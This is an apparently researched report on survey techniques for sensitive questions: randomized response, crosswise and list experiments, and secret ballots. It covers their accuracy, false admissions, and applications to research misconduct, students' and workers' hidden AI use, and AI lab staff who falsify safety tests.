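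In a survey of a single laboratory, a randomized question is likely to be less accurate than a direct one. Suppose 10% of staff took a safety shortcut and half of them would deny it if asked directly. With 150 respondents, the estimate from a direct question would typically be off by 5.3 percentage points, and the estimate from a spinner question would be off by 7.5, even if everyone answered it honestly. The randomized question becomes more accurate only above about 320 respondents. A laboratory's safety team will usually be smaller than that, so the method suits surveys that combine staff from several developers.

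### Dice, coins and birthdays

Later designs are easier to follow. In the forced-response version, the chance device sometimes tells people what to say. For example, respondents might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows 1, say "no" if it shows 6, and otherwise answer truthfully. In general, Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, give this formula:

π = (λ − probability of a forced "yes") / (1 − probability of a forced "yes" − probability of a forced "no")

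If 23.3% of respondents say "yes" in the die version, the estimate is (0.233 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 10%.

The crosswise question, which needs no dice, shows respondents two statements, such as "I recorded a safety test as passed without running it" and "My mother was born in January or February". They say only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. Someone whose answers differ may have falsified a test result, or may have a mother born in January or February.

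Warner's formula applies unchanged, with *p* as the chance that the birthday statement is true, about one in six, and λ as the share who answer "the same". If 767 of 1,000 engineers say "the same", the estimate is (0.767 + 0.167 − 1) / (0.333 − 1), or 10%. The mother's birthday is a better choice than the respondent's own, which the employer probably has on file.

The table compares the designs when the true rate is 10% and everybody follows the instructions. The last column shows how much a manager who obtained the answers would learn from the more incriminating answer.

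| Design | Standard error, 1,000 people | Standard error, 150 people | People giving the incriminating answer who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.9 points | 2.4 points | 100% |
| Spinner, *p* = 0.75 | 2.9 points | 7.5 points | 25% |
| Die, 1 means "yes" and 6 means "no" | 2.0 points | 5.2 points | 36% |
| Crosswise, two months of birthdays | 2.0 points | 5.2 points | 36% |
| Coin, heads means "yes" | 3.1 points | 8.1 points | 18% |

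The die and the birthday give identical figures because both reverse one answer in six on average. The coin best protects people who say "yes", but it is the least precise. Repeating a question weakens the protection. If a laboratory asked the same staff the die question three times, with a new roll each time, and could link their answers, about 93% of those who said "yes" every time would have done what the question asked about.

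### First tests against known conduct

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies from 1965 to 2000 that tested these formats on people whose conduct was already on record. On average, 38% of respondents falsely denied the conduct under randomized response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on questionnaires and 62% on a computer. These averages have standard errors of 10 to 19 points, and in two of the six studies face-to-face interviews did better than randomized response.

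The improvement was largest in a study of welfare and unemployment benefits. Among claimants who had broken the rules, 75% falsely denied it face to face and 81% did so on a computer, while between 51% and 54% still did so with two randomized formats. These claimants could lose money by admitting what they had done, which makes them somewhat like engineers whose jobs depend on their answers.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analysed 32 studies that compared randomized response with other formats but had no records to check the answers against. Randomized response appeared to do better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage was greater for more sensitive topics. For most topics, however, a higher estimate was counted as more accurate, which is reasonable only if nobody gives a false admission. The six studies with records could not test for false admissions, because everyone in them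 had done the thing in question.

### The Mississippi vote

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) reports a larger test, based on a referendum in Mississippi. In November 2011, voters there rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Admitting to a vote against it could be awkward in a conservative state. The researchers used public records to find people who had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition was unusually strong given the support for the Republican candidate for governor, and interviewed 2,655 people by telephone.

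In those counties, 65.3% of votes went against the amendment. When interviewers asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted against it, while 45% said they had voted for it. Almost 20% said they didn't know or refused to answer.

The researchers assigned 943 people to a coin version, in which they tossed a coin twice and kept the results to themselves. The first toss was for a practice question. On the real question, respondents were to say "yes" if the second toss was heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and "no" otherwise. Only opponents who tossed tails should say "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers estimates the share of opponents. Among those who answered, 31.5% said "no", which implies that 63% had voted against the amendment.

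After weighting for who took part, estimates from the direct question were off by an average of 24 percentage points across the counties, compared with 15 for a list experiment, which hides the sensitive item among others, and 4 for randomized response. Refusals and "don't know" answers together were also less common with randomized response (13%) than with the direct question (19%).

Privacy does not easily explain this success, though. The coin protected people who said "yes", but the embarrassing answer was "no", and an honest "no" could come only from someone who had not voted for the amendment. Some people may say "no" automatically when they distrust a procedure, which would have raised the estimate of opposition, moving it in the right direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found that counties with more wrong "no" answers to the practice question did not have higher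 estimates of opposition.

Not everybody followed the instructions. For the practice question, respondents had to say "yes" if the first toss was heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so "yes" was always correct, yet about 8% said "no". When interviewers later asked about the first toss, 65% of those who replied said it was heads. The researchers recalculated the result, assuming that some people had claimed heads without tossing a coin. The estimate fell to 55%, still much closer to the true figure than the result from the direct question.

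Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), however, found in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* that respondents in one national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of Americans were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest two reasons why the telephone results differed. Holbrook and Krosnick's telephone survey had no practice question, and its chance device determined which of two questions respondents answered, so they had to keep both in mind.

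Official returns also give only the vote totals for each side, so they cannot show whether the Mississippi respondents answered truthfully or whether false answers in opposite directions cancelled out.

### Cheating at dice

Höglinger and Jann avoided this problem by giving people a chance to cheat and then asking them about it. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to one of two games with a $2 prize.

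In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but only about one player in six should have won by chance. The number of extra winners showed that about 25% had cheated. In the other game, players won if they rolled a six, and the website recorded the roll. It was obvious that someone could check, and about 5% cheated.

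The survey then asked whether players had reported their result honestly. Some answered a direct question, while others answered a forced-response, crosswise or unrelated-question version. In the unrelated-question version, respondents thought of an acquaintance's house number. If its first digit was between 1 and 5, as it is about 78% of the time, they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one.

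In the prediction game, the direct, forced-response and unrelated-question formats all gave estimates of cheating below 5%. The crosswise question came closest, at about 15%. An ordinary comparison of methods would have rated it clearly the best.

Looking at cheats and honest players separately changes this conclusion. Among cheats, the estimated admission rate was 10% with the direct question and almost 30% with the crosswise question. But the crosswise question also classified 10.7% of honest players as cheats. Since honest players outnumbered cheats by three to one, those wrongly classified accounted for about half of the 15%.

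In the game with recorded rolls, the direct question gave an accurate total, and about 70% of cheats admitted what they had done. The crosswise question overstated cheating by about 8 points, while the forced-response estimate was slightly below zero. No randomized format had a higher admission rate than the direct question. Höglinger and Jann suggest that people who expected a direct lie to be discovered may have used the randomized format to hide a lie. Staff at a laboratory that keeps detailed logs could behave similarly, admitting a shortcut when asked directly because they assume the employer already knows.

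The stakes in these games were small, and people who do online tasks for a living may rush through instructions. The experiment is still more informative than a comparison of totals because it shows who gave the wrong answers.

### Innocent people who refuse to say "yes"

A negative estimate means that fewer people said "yes" than the die or coin alone would be expected to produce. Suppose 2% of engineers have falsified a test and researchers use the die version described earlier. If everyone follows the rules, 18% will say "yes". If 15% of respondents say "no" whatever the die shows, the share saying "yes" falls to 15.3%, and the formula gives an estimate of −2%.

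Innocent people have a reason to answer "no" when the die requires a "yes". In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, 2018) found that respondents worried that others would take a harmless answer as an admission. An engineer with a clean record who rolls a 1 has to say "yes" to having falsified a test, and may worry that whoever reads the results will forget that the die could have forced that answer.

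Several of the experiments produced lower estimates than direct questions did, and some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers presented it that way. This supports their explanation that respondents worry about their answers being misinterpreted, because confusion about the rules should cause errors whether or not the behaviour seems desirable. According to John and colleagues, a simple change designed to reduce this worry made the problem smaller.

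The crosswise question removes the temptation to give a safe answer, since neither "the same" nor "different" sounds like a confession. But without a safe answer to choose, people who find the question confusing or don't read it may pick one at random.

### What random answers do to the estimate

Let *r* be the share of respondents who choose between the two answers at random, and suppose everyone else follows the instructions. Half of the random answers will be "the same". The observed share is therefore:

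observed λ = (1 − *r*)λ + *r*/2

In Warner's formula, a λ of one half always produces an estimate of one half, whatever the value of *p*. Because the formula is linear, the overall estimate is a weighted average of the true rate and 50%:

estimate = (1 − *r*)π + *r*/2

If the true rate is 2% and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 5%, or 6.8%. More than two thirds of the apparent rule-breaking would come from inattention. Neither a larger sample nor a different birthday question would reduce this error.

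This bias is greatest for rare conduct, such as falsifying a safety test. It is zero when the true rate is 50% and negative above that. The same formula applies to Warner's spinner and to a die that forces "yes" and "no" equally often.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, looked for such errors by asking about things that almost nobody in their sample could have experienced. They surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel, giving a third of them direct questions and the rest crosswise questions. Asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%.

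The crosswise question also gave an estimate of excessive drinking 12 points higher than the direct question did. Without the two impossible items, researchers would probably have credited all of that increase to greater honesty. Höglinger and Diekmann could not trace the false admissions to any one cause. Some respondents hurried through the instructions, and some of the birthday questions may have worked badly, but each factor explained only part of the error.

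Random answers could produce a result similar to the average found in crosswise studies. Schnell and Thomas's *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications. The crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 percentage points higher. For rare conduct, a gap of almost 5 points would appear if 10% of people answered at random and nobody became more honest. The size of the gap alone is therefore not evidence of greater honesty, though this does not prove that random answers caused it.

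### Correcting for random answers

An item whose true answer is known can be used to estimate *r*. If the true share is zero, the formula reduces to *r*/2, so *r* is twice the estimate for that item. The corrected prevalence is then:

corrected π = (estimate − *r*/2) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose a survey of AI staff includes a crosswise question about having worked for a company that does not exist, and the estimate is 5%. Then *r* is 10%, and an estimate of 6.8% for falsified tests is corrected to (6.8% − 5%) / 0.9, or 2%.

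The correction assumes that people answer every item equally carelessly and have no preference between the two answers. The German results cast doubt on this, because the organ question implies that 16% answered at random and the Chagas question implies 10%. Correcting a crosswise estimate of 12% for some other behaviour would reduce it to 4.8% using the first rate and 7.8% using the second.

Correction also makes small surveys even less precise. With 150 respondents and the January-or-February question, the estimate of *r* would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a true *r* of 10% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

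### What defenders of the crosswise question reply

Supporters do not accept that the higher estimates are mainly errors. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 university students about a sensitive road-traffic behaviour and told some of them to make themselves look good. This instruction badly distorted the answers to the direct question but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. Students also thought the crosswise format was more confidential and harder to fake.

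The experiment supports the claim that people can't easily use the crosswise question to look innocent. It does not show how many people made false admissions by mistake, because anyone already answering at random would probably ignore the new instruction too.

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, addressed that criticism with a study designed to separate random answers from greater honesty. They argue that random answers alone do not explain the method's results. The dispute is partly about how the method is carried out. Höglinger and Diekmann themselves say that a better-designed crosswise question might produce fewer errors, though a practice question did not prevent errors in the German survey.

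Conduct that most people admit to would provide a useful test of crosswise questions, because random answers can only pull an estimate towards 50%. In the University of Chicago survey, about 60% of students said directly that they used AI. If a crosswise question gave 75%, purely random answers could not explain the increase. A rise from 2% to 7% for falsified safety tests would be much less persuasive, because random answers could explain it.

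### Dutch scientists and invented data

Scientists who invent data are probably the closest professional parallel to engineers who falsify safety tests, since both have a reputation to lose. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used randomized response to ask academics in all fields and at all ranks about such misconduct in the previous three years. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* reports that 6,813 people completed the survey. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data or results (95% interval 2.9% to 5.7%), and 4.2% had falsified them (2.8% to 5.6%).

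The added privacy made the estimates less precise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for each estimate, compared with about 0.25 for a direct question to the same number of people. The estimates are still usable because the survey was large. With the same design and only 150 respondents, the standard error would be almost 5 points, larger than the estimate itself.

The Dutch figures are higher than those from earlier surveys. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys that asked scientists directly and found that 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. The Dutch question covered only three years, so the percentages understate the gap.

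The two main explanations for this gap are that the Dutch academics were more candid because their answers could not expose them, or that some of them answered at random. If the chance device forced "yes" and "no" equally often, random answers from about 5% of respondents would raise the estimate from a true rate of 2% to 4.3%. Distrustful respondents who always said "no" would have lowered the estimate, so the true rate could also be above 4.3%. The intervals do not account for these errors, or for the possibility that academics with something to hide avoided the survey.

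Reports about colleagues suggest much more misconduct than self-reports do. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code* cites meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted falsification, fabrication or plagiarism, while 14% to 30% had observed it in others. The higher figures don't establish how many researchers commit misconduct, because many people may be describing the same person, as with teenagers who know someone who makes sexual AI images.

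The crosswise method can fail with smaller professional groups. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, a study of British biologists, reports that 1.1% admitted taking other people's ideas when asked directly, but that the crosswise estimate was negative. One explanation in the paper is that respondents did not feel well enough protected. Chance alone can also produce a negative estimate when the conduct is rare and the sample is small.

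### Putting the question to AI staff

A crosswise survey of AI developers would need far more people than most laboratories employ in safety work. If 2% of staff had falsified a test, pairing the question about falsification with one about whether the respondent's birthday falls in either of two given months would require about 3,300 respondents for a standard error of one percentage point. A direct question would require about 200 if everyone told the truth.

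Respondents would also need to control the source of chance. If a survey on a company laptop rolls a digital die, the employer may be able to recover the result and work out what each answer meant. A real coin, or the birthday of a relative unknown to the employer, is safer. Staff should be able to answer on their own devices, and researchers should not link answers from one year to the next.

Because the two formats fail in different ways, researchers could randomly assign staff to a direct or a randomized question and give both groups an item with a known answer. If the randomized format gave a higher estimate of the sensitive behavior and its estimate for the known item were near zero, greater honesty would be a plausible explanation. If both estimates were about 5 points too high, the survey would mostly have measured confusion. A short practice question before the sensitive one would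 help identify people who misunderstood the rules, as long as its correct answer was the same for everyone, as in Mississippi.

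## List experiments and concealed use of AI by students and workers

In a list experiment, respondents read several statements and say how many are true of them but not which ones, so they can admit to something sensitive without naming it. Researchers randomly assign respondents to a control group, which sees only harmless statements, or a treatment group, which sees the same statements plus a sensitive one.

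A survey of AI engineers might use this list:

- I cycle to work.
- I work from home at least one day a week.
- I have changed jobs in the past two years.
- In the past 12 months, I recorded a safety test as passed without running it.

The control group would see only the statements about cycling, working from home and changing jobs. An engineer in the treatment group who answers "two" has not revealed anything definite about safety tests. Because chance decides who sees which list, the harmless statements should add the same amount to the average in both groups, so the difference comes from the sensitive statement:

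estimated prevalence = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

If the means are 1.55 and 1.40, an estimated 15% of engineers falsified a test.

### How many respondents a list needs

The harmless statements protect respondents but make the estimate much less precise. Its standard error is √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the counts in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 500 people per group and a variance of 1 in each, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 6.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval around the 15% estimate would run from about 3% to 27%.

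Blair and colleagues used typical values from earlier list experiments to compare that format with direct questions. For a sample of 2,000, a true rate of 50% and a bias of 10 percentage points in the direct answers, the standard error was 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and their totals also include the other statements, which adds noise.

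List experiments are also less precise than most randomized formats. With the same typical values and a true rate of 10%, a survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the die question. With 150 people, the standard errors would be about 14 and 5.2 points.

A double list experiment recovers some of the lost precision. Everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and the sensitive statement appears in only one, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance. Researchers can also choose harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, such as "I cycle to work" and "I drive to work", so most people's counts are similar. Or they can ask everyone directly and use the list only for those who deny the conduct, which has reduced the variance by 12% to 50%.

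### When the counts mislead

The estimate is unbiased only if respondents count the sensitive statement truthfully and its presence does not change how they count the other statements. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to AI models instead of people, relies on the same two assumptions.

The truthfulness assumption is most likely to fail when every statement applies. In the engineers' survey, a count of four would reveal that the engineer had falsified a test, so some engineers may answer "three" instead, which lowers the estimate. If all three harmless statements are true of 5% of engineers, and 20% of that group falsified a test, then 1% of the treatment group would have a true count of four, and the estimate could fall by one percentage point. A count of zero reveals that the sensitive statement does not apply, which matters if the embarrassing answer is "no". Researchers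 therefore mix common and rare statements so that few people have a count of zero or the maximum.

The sensitive statement can also change how people respond to the rest of the list, which is called a design effect. An engineer who sees an accusation of fraud may give a low number to distance themselves from it. If 10% of the treatment group lowered their count by one for this reason, the estimate would fall by 10 percentage points.

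Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai devised a test for design effects. Without a design effect, adding a statement either raises a person's count by one or leaves it unchanged. For example, the share of people with a count of one or less should be no higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and no lower than the share of the control group with a count of zero, since those people can have a count of at most one on the longer list. The test makes both comparisons for every possible count and checks whether any violations are too large to be chance. A survey with a design effect can still pass, because a modest fall in some people's counts may not violate either limit.

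Careless answers can produce a positive estimate of rule-breaking even when nobody broke the rules. If people choose a number at random, the average will be 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference is 0.5, so random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as they do with the crosswise question. People who choose the same number, such as two, whichever list they get pull the estimate towards zero.

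### Cheating with chatbots

Three studies have compared direct questions about AI use with list experiments. Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed undergraduates in Vietnam. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) adapted Nguyen and Goto's method for the UK. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed paid participants in online research. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets where available, with Newton's calculated from the standard errors.

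| Study | Conduct | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Cheating with AI | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| Newton | Cheating with AI in the past 12 months | 8.9% (6.8–10.9) | 21.9% (9.2–34.6) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Ever using AI to help complete a study | 11.3% (8.7–14.3) | 14.2% (9.7–18.7) |

If the Vietnamese figures are accurate, about six in ten students who had cheated denied it when asked directly. The study found no significant gap between the list-experiment and direct-question estimates of intention to cheat, perhaps because intending to cheat is less incriminating than having cheated.

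Random answers alone are unlikely to explain the Vietnamese gap. If the true rate were 9.6% and careless respondents were equally likely to pick any available number, about 35% of the sample would have to answer at random to produce an estimate of 23.7%. A smaller share could explain part of the gap, since 10% answering at random would raise the estimate to 13.6%.

The UK study recruited students in their second year or above through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The list experiment had 616 students in the control group and 640 in the treatment group. Both groups saw six harmless statements, such as one about wearing glasses for reading, and the treatment group also saw one about cheating with AI on a university assessment during the past year. The control group then answered a direct question about cheating.

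The gap between the two UK estimates is 13 points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 26 points. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the questions. The direct question let students answer that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, an option the list didn't offer, and 9.4% chose it. If those students counted the list's statement as true, the comparable direct figure would be 18.3%, which is 3.6 points below the list estimate.

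The answer options for the list could also have raised the estimate. To avoid exposing anyone for whom all seven statements were true, Newton replaced "0" in the treatment group with "0 or 7". A student with a count of zero therefore had to choose an answer that could also mean cheating, and may have chosen "1" instead. In the control group, 34 students, about 5%, had a count of zero. If similar students in the treatment group avoided the combined option, the estimate could have risen by as much as 4 or 5 percentage points.

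Random answers would have pulled this study's estimate towards zero. Both groups had seven options, and the analysis treated "0 or 7" as zero, so random choices would average 3 in each group. In a pilot, many participants misread the task and entered the true statement's number instead of how many statements were true. Newton reworded the instructions, labelled the statements with letters and left the pilot out of the list analysis.

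In both studies, students decided for themselves what counted as cheating, so neither measured cheating as a university would define it. One UK student who admitted cheating had used AI to turn research notes into a first draft because of dyslexia. Another had asked AI for an essay plan and did not consider that cheating. The list format may make students more willing to admit what they regard as cheating, but it does not give them a common definition.

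### Later evidence on students and online participants

The survey of Prolific participants was larger and used a double list. Of the 2,500 people, 504 answered the direct question and 1,996 answered two lists of three harmless statements, with the sensitive statement added to one of the lists at random. They first had to solve a practice example correctly. The test for design effects showed no problem, and only about 1% of respondents gave the highest possible count on the longer lists.

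The list estimate and the direct estimate differed by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. The data are also consistent with a gap of about 8 points, so some participants may have hidden their use. But they may also have had less reason to hide it than the students, since the statement was worded as using AI "to help", with no mention of cheating or breaking rules.

Agreement between the formats does not show that either was right. Sehgal and colleagues also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other Prolific participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it to help with at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If the same share of them had used it for a study, the survey should have found a rate of at least 43% across its whole sample, three times the list estimate.

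The donors had long histories as participants, so they had had more opportunities to use AI. Most had used it on fewer than 2% of their submissions, and people in the survey may have forgotten such rare occasions. A list experiment can make people more willing to report AI use, but it doesn't help them remember it.

A much larger student survey, published in *Science* in May 2026, also used an indirect format. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, later described it in an interview with Kapoor. More than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities took part in spring 2024. About two thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all respondents, reported cheating with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

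These figures are well below the Vietnamese and UK list estimates. Chirikov called them conservative because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed, and noted that AI was less capable and less widely used in early 2024. O'Brien (2026) makes a similar point in *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* about how quickly such results become outdated. If cheating remained as common among daily users, the overall rate would rise as more students used AI daily.

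Bazer (2025), in *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, registered another list experiment, planned for 600 education students in the Philippines. Each list was to have four harmless statements, with a sensitive statement about using AI tools added for one group. The registry entry, dated March 2025, describes the trial as in development and lists no results. With 300 students in each group and a variance of 1, the estimate from one list would have a standard error of 8.2 percentage points. The trial also aimed to compare different types of students. The estimated difference between two equally sized types would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the trial could detect only a very large difference.

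### Secret use at work

No published list experiment appears to have measured whether employees hide AI use from their employer or break its AI rules. The Prolific participants did paid tasks, but they had no manager who could fire them and no colleagues who might think less of them. Survey findings about employees come from direct questions.

The largest academic survey on the subject, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, covered 48,000 people worldwide. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 58% of employees in the study regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Employees used free public tools more often than tools their employer provided, so some violations may have been only the use of an unapproved chatbot, though others may have involved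 giving it confidential data.

Many respondents admitted breaking the rules, so fear did not stop everyone from disclosing it. The true share could still be higher, and a list experiment would be a practical way to estimate it, because with 48,000 respondents its standard error would be below one percentage point.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, examined why people hide their use. Of 180 chatbot users recruited through Prolific, 112 (62%) said they had used one secretly. These users described 125 cases, of which 15% involved work tasks, 14% personal or professional relationships, and 10% schoolwork. The largest category, at 36%, involved sensitive topics such as health or sex. People in these cases often wanted to hide what they had discussed rather than their use of AI.

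The researchers examined the reasons, sometimes more than one per case, in the 77 cases that were clearly about hiding the use of AI itself. In 26 cases, users had moral doubts, such as feeling that they were cheating. In 15, they feared that others would judge their personality or attitude, and in eight, that others would doubt their ability. One participant hid from a boss that ChatGPT had helped write emails, for fear of seeming unable to write them alone.

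People's reasons for concealing AI use matter for the choice of survey format. A list experiment can hide an answer from an employer, but the respondent still has to count the sensitive statement as true. Blair and colleagues point out that the format therefore does not remove bias from respondents protecting their self-image. It may work better for employees who fear a manager's reaction than for those who feel like frauds.

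The 62% is an unreliable estimate of how common secret use is. Participants received 40 cents, plus 20 cents for each extra case they described, which gave them a small incentive to stretch the definition. The sample was also small, and much of what participants reported broke no rule.

In a follow-up experiment, 300 users imagined using a chatbot for one of six tasks. For general information searches, 16% said they would hide their chatbot use even if asked, compared with 54% across tasks such as schoolwork, work and messages to other people. This suggests that employers who ask their staff about AI use will get many false denials, although people may not act as they say they would in an imagined situation.

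Surveys by companies with software to sell are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a PagerDuty survey in which 66% of office professionals said they had used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a WalkMe survey of 2,037 American workers, in which the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open about using AI, or they may have stopped thinking of AI-assisted work as somebody else's.

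Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reports a much lower rate of secrecy. 42% of office workers used generative AI, and a third of those users, or about 14% of all office workers, kept it secret. Using a banned tool, hiding an allowed one and claiming credit for AI output are different kinds of conduct, so these percentages do not show a trend or give a range of estimates for one quantity.

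Researchers also need to separate deliberate violations from misunderstandings of policy. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) asked 100 freelancers how they interpreted their clients' AI policies and, separately, how they would use AI in practice. A list experiment on employees could similarly name a specific act, such as "I pasted confidential company data into a chatbot that my employer had not approved", instead of asking about breaking policy.

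### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, including unpublished ones. They compared list and direct estimates in 264 cases where researchers had predicted that people would misreport. In the 196 cases where researchers had predicted under-reporting, the direct estimate was an average of 3.5 percentage points lower than the list estimate, according to a later correction, *Errata*. For vote selling, which is illegal in most places, the average gap was 8.4 points. Questions about racial and religious prejudice showed little sign of under-reporting.

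The gaps of 13 and 14 points in the UK and Vietnamese studies are unusually large, though gaps this large have been found before. The review estimated that, in about half of under-reporting cases, the true gap would lie between 11 points of under-reporting and 4 points of over-reporting. Many researchers told the reviewers that they had run a list experiment, found nothing and not tried to publish it. If this also happens in research on AI, published gaps will tend to be larger than the typical gap.

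Small differences in wording can matter. After Kenya's 2007 election, a survey asked some people whether they had received money from a party or politician, and others whether they had voted for someone because of such money. List and direct estimates were similar for receiving money, but for voting because of it, the list estimate was clearly higher than the direct one. Similarly, people may readily say they use AI at work but hide that they let it write a safety report they were supposed to write themselves.

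A direct question often estimates how common something is more accurately than a list experiment, even when some people lie. Counting both bias and random error, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 people. Detecting whether people are hiding something takes even larger samples. With 1,000 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two methods' estimates only if that difference is at least about 16 points.

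These thresholds practically rule out list experiments for rare conduct, because under-reporting cannot exceed the true rate. If 2% of engineers had falsified a test and all of them denied it, a direct question would underestimate the rate by 2 percentage points. A list experiment would need about 7,500 respondents to reduce its typical error to that level.

Even for common conduct, a list experiment may remove only part of the bias. In the Mississippi referendum study, list estimates were still wrong by an average of 15 points.

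### Secret ballots

The ballot-bag method protects respondents without adding noise. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, developed it from the secret ballots that early opinion pollsters used. During a face-to-face interview, the respondent privately writes the answer on an unsigned sheet of paper, folds it, puts it in a transparent bag and mixes it with the sheets already there. Respondents can see why nobody will be able to identify their answer. The estimate is the share of sheets marked "yes".

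The researchers tested the method in Egypt between November 2022 and April 2024 with 8,385 people who had applied to job programmes for unemployed young adults. They asked whether participants planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each participant answered through a direct question, a double list experiment and the ballot-bag question, in separate parts of the interview.

Among men, 8.7% said "yes" to the direct question and 13.2% did so on paper, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 15.3%. The list experiment's standard error was 3.4 times the ballot-bag's. In the test of whether the programmes had changed people's plans, the ballot-bag showed a fall of five percentage points among men, but the list experiment was too imprecise to detect any effect.

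The list experiment worked less well for women, whose rates were about 1% to 2% in all three formats. The researchers used information that appeared both on the ballots and in the main survey to estimate that only 23% of women who said "yes" on paper also included the statement in their list count. They suggest that some women did not understand the list format, though the estimate is uncertain because so few women planned to migrate.

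No record existed of who planned to migrate, so the test cannot confirm the ballot-bag figures. The agreement between the ballot-bag and list results among men is encouraging, because the two formats have different weaknesses. Some bags went missing, which removed about 9% of the answers, but giving more weight to the groups with missing ballots changed the men's estimate only from 13.2% to 12.9%.

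A secret paper ballot could suit a single AI laboratory, where list experiments are too imprecise. If all 150 members of a safety team put a ballot in a bag and 15 ballots were marked "yes", the admitted rate would be exactly 10%, whereas a list experiment would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Tick boxes would prevent anyone from recognising handwriting, and an outside researcher could hold the bag.

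Anonymous ballots can still reveal individual answers in a small group. Crépon and colleagues used coloured paper to distinguish people in the job programmes from the comparison group. If a laboratory used a different colour for each team and all five ballots from one team were marked "yes", management would know what every member had admitted. Remote staff could not see the bag, and if they used an online form instead, they would have to trust a promise of anonymity they couldn't check.

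## False admissions and careless answers

Secret ballots, dice and lists encourage people who broke a rule to admit it, but they don't stop others from saying "yes" by mistake. An engineer may tick the wrong box, or may count as a violation a test that an automated system skipped without anyone's knowledge. On paid panels, some respondents don't read the questions. When the conduct is rare, false admissions can easily outnumber true ones.

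### How false admissions outnumber true ones

Let π be the true prevalence. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the question, meaning the share of people who did the thing and say "yes". Let *f* be the false-yes rate, the share of people who did not do it and still say "yes". People who did it contribute π*s* to the share of "yes" answers, and everyone else contributes (1 − π)*f*, so:

observed rate = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

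Suppose 1% of 10,000 respondents have falsified a safety test, 60% of those admit it, and 5% of the rest say "yes" by mistake:

| | Falsified a test | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Said "yes" | 60 | 495 | 555 |

The survey shows a rate of 5.6%, more than five times the true rate, and about nine in ten of the admissions are false. Forty people denied what they had done, but there were twelve times as many false admissions. The two errors would cancel out only if the false-yes rate were 0.4%.

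With the same candour and the same false-yes rate, the problem shrinks as the conduct becomes more common:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of admissions that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 61% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 8% |

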